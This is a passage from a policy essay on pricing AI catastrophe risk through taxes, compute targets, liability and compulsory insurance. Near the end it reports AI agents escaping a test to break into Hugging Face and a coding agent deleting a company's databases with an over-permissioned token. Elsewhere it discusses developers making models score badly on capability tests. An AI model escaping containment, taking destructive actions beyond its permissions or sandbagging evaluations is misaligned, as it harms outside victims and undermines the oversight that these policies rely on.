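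Much of this movement came from choices about values rather than new climate science. At a 2% discount rate, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $13.80 today, compared with $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. A government can also leave the damage out of its estimates. When the agency repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion but did not estimate the health and environmental costs, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026).

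Setting a tax on AI risk would involve similar arguments, though the discount rate would matter less if the disaster were expected within ten years. The larger difference is that there is better data on carbon. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and economists can compare hot and cool years in thousands of places to see how heat affects deaths and harvests. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, while 10^18 operations can train a translation tool or a model that helps make a pathogen.

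Even with all this data, estimates of the social cost of carbon are weakest for abrupt climate catastrophes, because there are few past examples to learn from. Those catastrophes are also the part of the calculation that most resembles AI risk.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this weakness could make the calculation meaningless. His "dismal theorem" concerns fat tails, where the chance of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 10,000, and so on, each size adds one expected death, and the total grows forever unless something limits the loss.

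In Weitzman's version, the loss is in welfare, which he assumed falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the expected loss can be infinite when people have little data on the worst outcomes. In that case, society should give up almost everything to avoid even a slight risk, and no finite tax is high enough.

William Nordhaus replied that the result requires both a very fat tail and an unlimited dislike of losing the last bit of consumption. People do not behave as though their dislike were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death for money or convenience. Robert Pindyck showed that any limit on the loss of welfare makes the answer finite. The theorem would also require unlimited spending on asteroids, pandemics and every other possible catastrophe, which is impossible.

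These replies work, but Weitzman's warning still applies when the estimate is finite. Suppose each tenfold larger disaster is only five times less likely. The seven sizes from 1,000 deaths to a billion then add expected deaths in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The largest disaster accounts for about half the total, so the tax rate depends mostly on the outcome that people know least about.

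### The case for setting a rate anyway

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) show that, for a single firm, a tax equal to expected harm is the best policy available to officials who know neither the true harm nor the firm's costs. They reject uncertainty about harm as a reason to prefer a limit.

Suppose a training run will do either $10 million or $190 million of harm, with equal chances. One developer would gain $300 million from such a run and another $50 million, but officials do not know these figures. If officials set a tax of $100 million, the expected harm, the first developer goes ahead and the second stops, and society's expected gain is $200 million. That gain would be zero if officials banned both runs and $150 million if they allowed both. A single tradable permit would match the tax, but only because officials happened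 to guess the right number of permits.

A cap is equivalent to a tax of zero up to some quantity and an impossibly high tax beyond it, so officials who choose a cap still have to estimate harm. If they weigh costs against benefits and forbid a run worth $1 billion to its developer, they must believe it would do at least $1 billion of expected harm. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, that means believing the run would raise the chance of one by at least 1 in 100,000.

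Kaplow and Shavell also respond to the concern that a tax protects people too little against very large harms. Officials could raise the rate per FLOP as runs get larger. They could charge $100 million for a run the size of Grok 4 and $20 billion for one ten times larger, if they thought the danger rose that steeply.

Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes that the harm from an activity is unrelated to the firm's cost of reducing it. This is reasonable for smoke, because a chemical's effect on the lungs has little to do with the price of a filter. But in AI, the developer that would lose most by cancelling a run may be the one with the most dangerous model. Kaplow and Shavell say that a different tax schedule would then be best and would still work better than a limit, but officials would have to know how harm and cost are related.

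When many firms contribute to one harm, the right tax rate for each depends on what the others do. Kaplow and Shavell's argument then rests partly on an informal judgement that firms and officials will learn the right rates after a modest number of tax periods. Makers of a polluting product can repeat this process every year, but AI developers might not have enough time to do so before a catastrophe.

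*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax that doesn't require an estimate of damage. The tax is T = R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its misalignment, meaning how badly it fits what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system with $10 billion of revenue and an M of 0.02 would owe $200 million. The formula is easy to apply once someone has measured M, but the rate isn't tied to expected harm, and like other revenue taxes, it collects nothing from models without customers.

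### From a spending figure to a tax rate

Jones estimates how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk, assuming developers will build it anyway. In his model, people give up consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a decade. They should keep spending until another dollar is worth as much to them in consumption as in added safety.

His rough calculation multiplies three numbers. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is about 1.8% of national income. His full baseline gives 15.8% a year. It assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's income would remove a quarter of it. Counting one future generation raises the result to 29.5%.

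Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The answer averaged 8.1%, and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. For comparison, the United States lost about 4% of its output in limiting Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. In Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, Jones says he cannot give the exact number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year.

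These estimates support large spending on safety more strongly than they support any particular tax. They describe the total risk and how well money reduces it, but setting a corrective tax requires knowing the harm from one more unit of whatever is taxed. In some of the simulations where the best level of spending is zero, there is almost no risk, but in others the risk is real and spending does little to reduce it. A corrective tax should still be positive in the latter simulations, because not training the model would remove the danger.

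Lashkari doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI development are separate choices, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to pay for safety research. The $310 billion is more than 600 times what Grok 4 cost to train, so a tax on final training runs alone could hardly raise that much.

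### What officials could defend

No order of magnitude for the tax rate looks defensible. The added probability could plausibly vary by a factor of 100,000 and the loss by a factor of 800, and the way officials divide a shared risk between runs could change one developer's bill by a factor of 90 or more. Better surveys might narrow the range for the probability somewhat, but the other two ranges depend on moral choices and on knowing which models will turn out to be dangerous.

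A positive tax rate is easier to defend for some bases than for others. A tax on estimated risk is positive by definition, because it applies only to danger that assessors believe a model adds. The rate should very likely also be positive for publishing the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen. A positive rate on compute is harder to defend, because faster development might bring safety sooner and ordinary computing may benefit outsiders. A compute tax is most likely to be justified on the largest training runs by developers with weak safeguards.

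Officials could set a minimum tax with one further assumption. Suppose they give a 1% chance to the view that a leading run adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of the 10-million-death disaster. The average of all the views is then at least one in a million, even if everyone else thinks the run adds nothing, and the tax is at least $100 million. This argument is sound only if no credible expert thinks the run lowers the risk, so it depends on first settling whether the run raises or lowers it. The 1% is also a judgement, and a critic could fairly say that it lets a small group of pessimists set the tax.

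A legislature could still adopt such a floor and be open that it is a judgement, much as governments do when they set a value on a life. A tax of $100 million on each of ten runs a year would raise $1 billion, which could pay for oversight. But like the 70-cent rate, it would do little to slow developers that expect to earn billions from a model.

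## Setting the rate to meet a target

Under Baumol and Oates's standards-and-prices approach, officials choose a target, such as a limit on the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and tax every source of the pollution at the same rate. If pollution stays above the target, they raise the rate and check again. They have to measure the pollution but not the damage it does.

The target is a political choice. Baumol and Oates admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, but governments decide how much of most public services to provide in the same way. Officials can also tighten the target if polluters reach it more cheaply than expected. Central banks similarly choose a target rate of inflation and raise interest rates if prices rise too fast.

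### Why a single rate costs least

Suppose two factories must remove 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide between them. Factory A can remove its first tonne for $1, its second for $2, and so on. Each tonne costs factory B four times as much, so its first costs $4 and its second $8. If officials order each factory to remove 50 tonnes, removal costs $6,375 in total. Under a tax of just over $80 a tonne, A removes 80 tonnes and B removes 20, and removal costs $4,080 in total.

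No other way of dividing the 100 tonnes is cheaper. If B removed one more tonne and A one fewer, B would spend $84 and A would save only $80. If A removed the extra tonne instead, it would spend $81 and B would save $80. Firms that face the same tax all stop cutting at about the same marginal cost, so no swap between them can save money. Officials get this result without knowing either factory's costs. Baumol and Oates cite one calculation for water quality in which a uniform tax would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

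The proof requires each firm to make its products as cheaply as it can, but not to maximise profit, so it would cover an AI developer that gives up profit to grow faster. It also requires each firm to treat the tax rate and the prices of its inputs as outside its control, which is doubtful for a handful of developers that buy a large share of the world's AI chips.

The result also applies only when the target is a total amount of training compute, which a single rate per operation reaches at the lowest cost. If the aim is to hold back the most capable model, the cheapest policy focuses on the leading developers, and a uniform tax makes everyone else cut back for little benefit.

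### What officials still need to know

Baumol and Oates recommend this approach only where welfare falls steadily and steeply as the activity grows, over most of the relevant range. Their reason is that officials who know too little to calculate a tax cannot be sure what a target will do either.

If each extra tonne of smoke does much more harm than good, cutting smoke by 30%, 40% or 50% would leave a city better off, so choosing the wrong target matters less. If the harm only slightly exceeds the good, the gain may not pay for the inspectors. If some of the activity does more good than harm, a strict target could leave society worse off than no policy. Baumol and Oates thought much pollution fell into the first case, because it was clearly bad for health and many plants could reduce their waste surprisingly cheaply.

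AI meets the condition less clearly. Ordinary computing may benefit outsiders, and in some economic models slowing down raises the risk of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. Today's models can teach them more, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account delay could postpone very large benefits. Officials would have to be convinced that slowing down does more good than harm, though they would not have to put a number on the harm.

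### When the regulator guesses wrong

Suppose a government wants to cut the use of computing by 40%. It needs to know the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Suppose it guesses −1, but the true figure is −0.5. If use is proportional to the price raised to the power of the elasticity, the government will calculate that the price must rise by 67%, but that rise will cut use by only 23%.

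The regulator can infer an elasticity of −0.5 from the 23% fall after a 67% price rise, and calculate that the price has to rise to 178% above its original level. The second attempt then reaches the target exactly, as long as nothing else has changed.

Suppose demand grows by 50% between rounds because developers have found more profitable uses for computing. The table starts with both price and use at 100, and the target is 60.

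| Round | Use if the price had stayed at 100 | Price including tax | Actual use | Cut from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 167 | 77 | 23% |
| 2, no growth in demand | 100 | 278 | 60 | 40% |
| 2, demand up 50% | 150 | 278 | 90 | 10% |
| 3, demand up another 50% | 225 | 625 | 90 | 10% |

The regulator knows the right elasticity by the second round but still misses the target, because it sets each price using the previous round's demand. If this continues, the price has to rise 2.25-fold every round just to keep use at 90. The regulator could have met the target in the second round by forecasting the growth in demand and charging 625.

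Growth also makes the elasticity harder to estimate. If demand had risen by 50% during the first round, use would have gone up by 16% despite the higher price. A regulator who ignored that growth might have concluded that the tax did not work.

Berta's history of these ideas, *Efficiency Without Optimality* (2020), reports that critics saw this weakness early. John Dales, who proposed tradable pollution permits in 1968, called the tax approach a "trial-and-error procedure". W. David Montgomery, who proved in 1972 that permits could also meet a target at the lowest cost, found repeated changes in the tax "cumbersome and politically unattractive". With permits, growth in demand raises the permit price while the total stays the same. Berta replies that both men assumed the market would find the right price at no cost. That is a fair point, but permits still have the advantage when demand grows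 quickly, if the government can enforce the total.

### Switzerland's automatic increases

Switzerland has used a version of this approach since 2008, with a levy on heating oil, natural gas and other fossil fuels for heat. According to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007), emissions from heating fuels in 2006 were 4.6% below their 1990 level, short of a 6% target, so the levy began at CHF 12 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) set out later increases that would take effect only if emissions stayed too high.

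| Year measured | Emissions that triggered the levy or an increase (share of 1990) | Actual emissions | New levy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Above 94% | 95.4% | CHF 12 from 2008 |
| 2012 | Above 79% | Above 79% | CHF 60 from 2014 |
| 2014 | Above 76% | Above 78% | CHF 84 from 2016 |
| 2016 | Above 73% | Between 73% and 76% | CHF 96 from 2018 |
| 2020 | Above 67% | 69% | CHF 120 from 2022 |

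In 2014 and 2016, missing the target by a wider margin would bring a larger increase in the rate. The ranges for those two years follow from the rates the government later charged, CHF 84 and then CHF 96 (Climate Action Tracker, 2022). Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* gives the 2020 figure.

The levy rose tenfold and emissions fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2020, though mild winters and other policies may explain part of the drop. Yet emissions missed every target in the table. The Federal Office for the Environment explains that the government fixed the steps in advance so that households and companies could plan. The size of each increase therefore depended on a schedule rather than on new evidence about how people responded to the levy. Each target was also stricter than the one before.

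The adjustments were also slow, because emissions in one year determined the levy two years later. The last step depended on emissions in 2020, but the government did not add it to the ordinance until November 2020, so the threat of that increase could hardly have changed that year's emissions.

After that the levy stopped rising, because CHF 120 was the most the law allowed. In June 2021 voters narrowly rejected a new law that would have raised the maximum to CHF 210, although Swissinfo's *CO2 tax rise supported by three-quarters of Swiss residents* suggested that the increase was popular. The government later proposed keeping the levy at CHF 120 and exempting companies that committed to eventually cutting their emissions to zero, according to WHTC. The levy was still CHF 120 in 2026, according to the Federal Office for the Environment, even though the government returns two thirds of the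 revenue to the public and businesses.

The exemptions also weaken the least-cost argument. The levy does not cover petrol and diesel, and companies that have promised to cut their emissions face a different incentive from those that pay. Switzerland may therefore be paying for expensive cuts in some places while ignoring cheaper ones elsewhere.

### Britain's carbon values

British civil servants put a value on carbon emissions when they compare the costs and benefits of projects such as a new road or an insulation programme, though nobody pays it. Until 2009 they based the value on estimates of climate damage. They then switched to the estimated cost of the most expensive measure needed to meet the country's emissions targets.

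Under the 2009 method, a tonne emitted in 2030 had a central value of £70. In 2021, after Parliament adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, the government raised that value to £280. The increase came mainly from the stricter target, and inflation explains only a small part of it.

The British method avoids estimating climate damage, but officials have to forecast the cost of technologies that companies may not use for decades. With a tax, officials could at least see when the forecast was wrong, because companies would cut their emissions by more or less than expected. They get no such feedback from a value used only in government calculations.

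### What an AI target could measure

The simplest AI target would be a limit on how fast training compute grows at the leading developers. Officials could track this growth from developers' reports. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If officials wanted to slow this to twofold, and the price elasticity of demand for compute were −0.5, the tax would have to make compute 6.25 times as expensive after one year and 39 times as expensive after two. At an elasticity of −1, compute would have to be 2.5 and 6.25 times as expensive. Nobody knows the actual elasticity. Even a successful tax would not slow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

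Officials could instead aim to slow the growth in the length of task that AI models can complete, which METR measures. They could still tax compute, much as Baumol and Oates would tax waste to make a river cleaner. Unlike a fixed tax on compute, this tax would rise if better training methods pushed growth above the target, and no one would have to estimate algorithmic efficiency. But a compute tax also encourages better training methods, so the rate might have to rise very steeply to offset them. METR's tests are also less reliable for the strongest models.

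A third possible target is the share of AI research that AI does. This is closest to the danger that worries Amodei most, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. But only the developers have the records, and they would have to agree on whether to count hours, lines of code or research decisions. Otherwise, two companies doing the same work could report very different shares.

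Amodei wants independent evaluators embedded in each company with roughly the access of an employee. They could check the research records. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says developers have not fully granted this access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a government could write rules for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game.

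### The 2026 calls to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. The request does not specify a measure of progress or a target.

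Amodei's September plan calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but does not define that rate. The closest he comes to a number is the extra year or two he hopes to gain before models reach critical levels of capability. Officials could turn this into a target if they decided what level was critical. Suppose it is the ability to complete tasks 16 times as long as today's models can. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, models would get there in about 14 months. Gaining a year would require a doubling time of 6.6 months, and gaining two years would require 9.6 months. If the critical level were 256 times today's, a doubling time of 5.1 months would be enough to gain a year.

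*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Under the proposal, a much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

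These are waiting periods for individual models, so a tax authority could not use them directly as targets for the industry. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Under his plan, a government agency would block models that crossed a threshold unless safety had improved to match, but he does not propose specific thresholds. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar renewed his call for a ban.

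A standards-and-prices tax would address one of the AI companies' complaints. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view that AI development may soon have to slow, but that no company can afford to slow down alone. A single tax rate would raise computing costs for all of them at once, at least in the countries that charged it.

Somebody would still have to choose the target. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A leading company might prefer a target that makes it hard for rivals to catch up. Baumol and Oates assign the choice to elected governments, which could take the companies'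 advice but would have good reason to be wary of it.

### When a missed target cannot be undone

Trial and error works for a river because the water can usually recover from a year of too much waste. It is much riskier for AI if a missed target allows a catastrophe. A regulator as slow as Switzerland's would respond two years after a miss, and by then, at METR's latest rate, models could complete tasks about a hundred times as long.

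Officials could reduce this danger by starting with a tax that is probably too high and lowering it later. In the earlier example, a regulator that guessed an elasticity of −0.25 would raise the price by 672%, and use would fall by 64% instead of the targeted 40%. The regulator would learn the true elasticity just as well, and if demand then grew by 50%, use would still be 46% below the starting level. However, developers would cancel some useful work during the year when the tax was too high.

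That would be hard to get through a legislature. Switzerland started with a low levy, and voters later refused a higher maximum. Officials could also adjust the rate every quarter under a formula written into the law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei warning that laws take time while AI advances quickly. A formula would need only one law, but legislators would have to let an agency raise a tax severalfold without another vote.

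A cap set somewhat above the target would limit the damage from a bad guess at the tax rate, but only if the danger came from exceeding the target. Neither the tax nor the cap would prevent a catastrophe caused by a model that stayed within it.

### Weak measures and early training

A target is less useful if the measurement behind it is unreliable. If officials set the rate to meet a target for task length, developers would have some reason to make their models score badly. This incentive would be weaker than under a tax on each model's own score, because a developer's bill would depend on its own compute and a rate shared by the whole industry. A developer that hid its model's ability would share the benefit of a lower rate with all its rivals.

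This protection fails if the target follows the single best model, because that model's developer could then affect everyone's tax rate by itself. Officials could use the average of several leading models instead, but a single unusually dangerous model would then have less effect on the rate.

Developers may also rush to train models before an expected tax increase. Suppose officials announce that the tax will rise from 70 cents to $2 per 10^18 FLOP in January. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP for the spring could save $130 million by finishing it before the new year, but this would leave less time for safety work. Carbon taxes have a similar problem, which economists call the green paradox. Owners of oil may sell it faster if they expect a higher tax later.

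The shortage of chips would limit the rush. A government could also reduce the incentive to train early by charging developers for each model every year they use it, at that year's rate. Training early would then save little on a model that stayed in use for several years, but people who had downloaded its weights would not pay the annual charge.

Warning companies about future tax increases can also help. Baumol and Oates recommend it so that polluters can build flexible factories, and an AI developer that expects a steep tax may build fewer data centres. If a few developers account for most of the compute, each may also limit its use to avoid triggering the next increase. But a rich developer could deliberately exceed the target if it expected the higher rate to hurt its rivals more.

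## Compulsory insurance and liability as a private price on risk

Liability law puts a price on harm without officials having to calculate a tax rate. After harm occurs, a court adds up the damage and orders the developer to pay. If an AI model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage, its developer will pay $100,000 on average, the same as under a corrective tax. Safeguards that halve the chance save the developer $50,000 in expected damages. But the developer has to estimate the chance itself, and if it is too optimistic it will take too little care, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

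The amount also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer was careless. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts in practice compare the developer with the rest of its industry. If every developer takes too little care, none of them looks negligent. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that they should also apply it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

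### Losses too large to pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has no financial reason to worry about the part it cannot pay for.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the AI policy analyst Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball values the company at $800 billion, so even if the victims took all of it, 84% of the damage would go uncompensated.

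Baker thinks the company would go bankrupt well before that, perhaps at $400 billion, because much of its value would vanish in the disaster. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance, society's expected loss is $500 million, while the company's is $40 million. In his model, where about $20 million of safety spending cuts the risk tenfold, the company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The extra $22 million would prevent about $100 million of expected harm.

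The problem is worse for smaller companies and larger disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, according to Lawfare. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could probably pay for damage on the scale of Katrina but not the pandemic, while a start-up could pay for neither.

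### From a lawsuit to a premium

Compulsory insurance turns a payment that may never come into a bill that arrives every year. The insurer charges

premium = expected covered loss + loading

The expected covered loss is the chance of each loss multiplied by the amount the insurer would pay, up to the policy's limit. The loading covers the insurer's expenses and profit, its uncertainty about the risk, and the cost of holding enough capital to pay a very large claim.

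The policy limit matters greatly for catastrophes. With a $500 million policy, the expected covered loss from Ball's cyberattack is $50,000, or 0.01% of the expected harm. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 8%, the developer would pay $40 million a year, nearly all of it loading.

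Insurance also has an advantage over liability alone when developers are too optimistic, because the insurer sets the premium from its own view of the danger. But the insured developer no longer pays for the first $500 million of damage, which weakens its reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to offset it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, charging careful ones less, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety rules. Compulsory cover reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

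### Punitive damages and a government insurer

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls the worst harms "practically non-compensable", because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the money. He would have courts charge for these uninsurable risks by adding punitive damages to lawsuits over smaller accidents that had a similar cause.

The earlier training run had a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster, which amounts to $100 million of expected harm. Suppose the resulting model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a related $10 million accident. To make the developer expect to pay $100 million for the larger danger, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1 in 10, the right award would be $1 billion. Juries would therefore need to estimate the tiny probability of disaster,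 which tax officials cannot estimate reliably, as well as the probability of the smaller accident.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. American courts rarely accept punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and these would be a thousand times the compensation. Trout also expects juries' estimates to vary widely, and thinks developers might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

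He proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort instead. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each run, and in return the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, using an official estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Officials would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

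Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answer is more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts answer that a run is dangerous, but on average they predicted that only 15% would, those who gave that answer earn a reward. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer pays best as long as most other people are honest. Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

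The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong or disagree widely. The fee is a compute tax based on an expert survey, and Trout describes it as a Pigouvian tax seen from another angle. He criticises the old government fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the reactor more carefully. A fee on effective compute would have the same flaw unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards.

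Trout would spend the revenue on safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. Three developers that gave $1 million each would produce a $9 million grant, while one developer that gave $3 million would get no match.

### What California signed

Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits in return for certification. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version in which a state commission would choose private verification organisations to certify models that met their requirements.

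On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill, without the commission or the legal shield. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the result. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

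The law does not require insurance, but insurers could use the audits to decide whom to cover and at what price. The law also preserves victims' claims, whereas a bill proposed in Illinois would have shielded developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. According to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI had supported that bill but later rejected the shield and backed a bill requiring safety frameworks. Such a shield would remove the financial incentive to prevent disasters whose harm already exceeds the developer's own losses.

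### The nuclear precedent

American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not buy enough insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and insurers pooled their money to provide cover. The current system has three layers.

A US nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must pay a "retrospective premium". Since an inflation adjustment in 2023, the maximum premium has been about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives an older total of about $13.5 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond these layers, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining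 victims.

A $10 billion accident would cost the insurers $500 million and the industry another $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. A similar proposal in Lawfare would have AI developers jointly pay for damage that one of them could not afford. If ten developers each promised $10 billion, victims could count on $100 billion, which is only 2% of the loss in Ball's example. Developers might also resist letting rivals inspect their models, which are far more secret than reactor designs.

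The cap does not solve the judgment-proof problem for the worst nuclear accidents. If an accident cost $100 billion, the two layers would leave about 84% unpaid, the same share as in Ball's cyberattack example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* nevertheless recommends a similar structure for AI, with private companies bearing the first losses and the government the rest. It argues that the government could demand security measures and contributions in return. That is a reasonable bargain if the government would end up paying for a disaster anyway.

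### Whether insurers made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Its inspectors give each plant a rating that can raise the premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree with government inspection reports and with a private safety index that the industry keeps.

In 1981 researchers calculated from insurers' premiums that the insurers expected a reactor core to be damaged about once in every 400 years of operating one reactor. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

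This is the best available evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster better than officials, but it may overstate their skill. A premium includes loading, a charge on top of expected loss, so an estimate that treats most of the premium as expected loss overstates how high the insurer thought the risk was. If the risk turned out to be high, an insurer that charged extra only because it knew little would then seem to have judged it correctly.

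The evidence also does not show that insurance made nuclear plants safer. Government inspectors visited the same plants, operators had billions of dollars of their own equipment to protect, and there was no comparable group of uninsured American reactors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the modest claim that insurers can help to model risks and develop safer designs but cannot fully replace regulation.

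### What insurers sold in 2026

Most AI insurance covers companies that use AI, and insurers have been removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. In January Verisk, which writes the standard wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes claims for injury, property damage and advertising, while a narrower one excludes only claims for advertising and personal wrongs such as defamation. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

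Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, and that most customers have not checked their policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. She has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company sells evidence to underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price.

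Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly confirmed that an attack using AI still counts as an attack. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for problems such as false outputs, poor performance and copyright infringement.

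Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Trout thinks it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A large claim that isn't catastrophic can also exceed a developer's cover. According to EconoFact, Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

Insurers have not generally withdrawn cyber cover in response to the year's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, and that most insurers are clarifying what they cover instead of adding exclusions. Some are discussing an exclusion for events in which one AI model causes losses at many companies at once.

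The incidents did expose a gap in insurance for the company whose agent attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, explains that the victim of such an attack may well be insured, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company whose agent attacks may not be insured, because its cyber policy may not extend to harm its agent does elsewhere, and its professional liability policy usually requires a wrongful act by the company itself.

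A company's own agent can also do damage without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. It broke safety rules by using an access token that carried too many permissions, but the token was valid. Many cyber policies cover only losses from a security breach, and it is unclear whether this was one.

### What underwriters look at

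Underwriters rarely use the measures that AI regulators use. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advises them to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, what the system can reach, and whether employees use unauthorised AI tools. These questions suit a bank that has bought an AI agent, but they do not cover training compute or dangerous capabilities, and they would not show whether a developer's new model could help someone make a pathogen.

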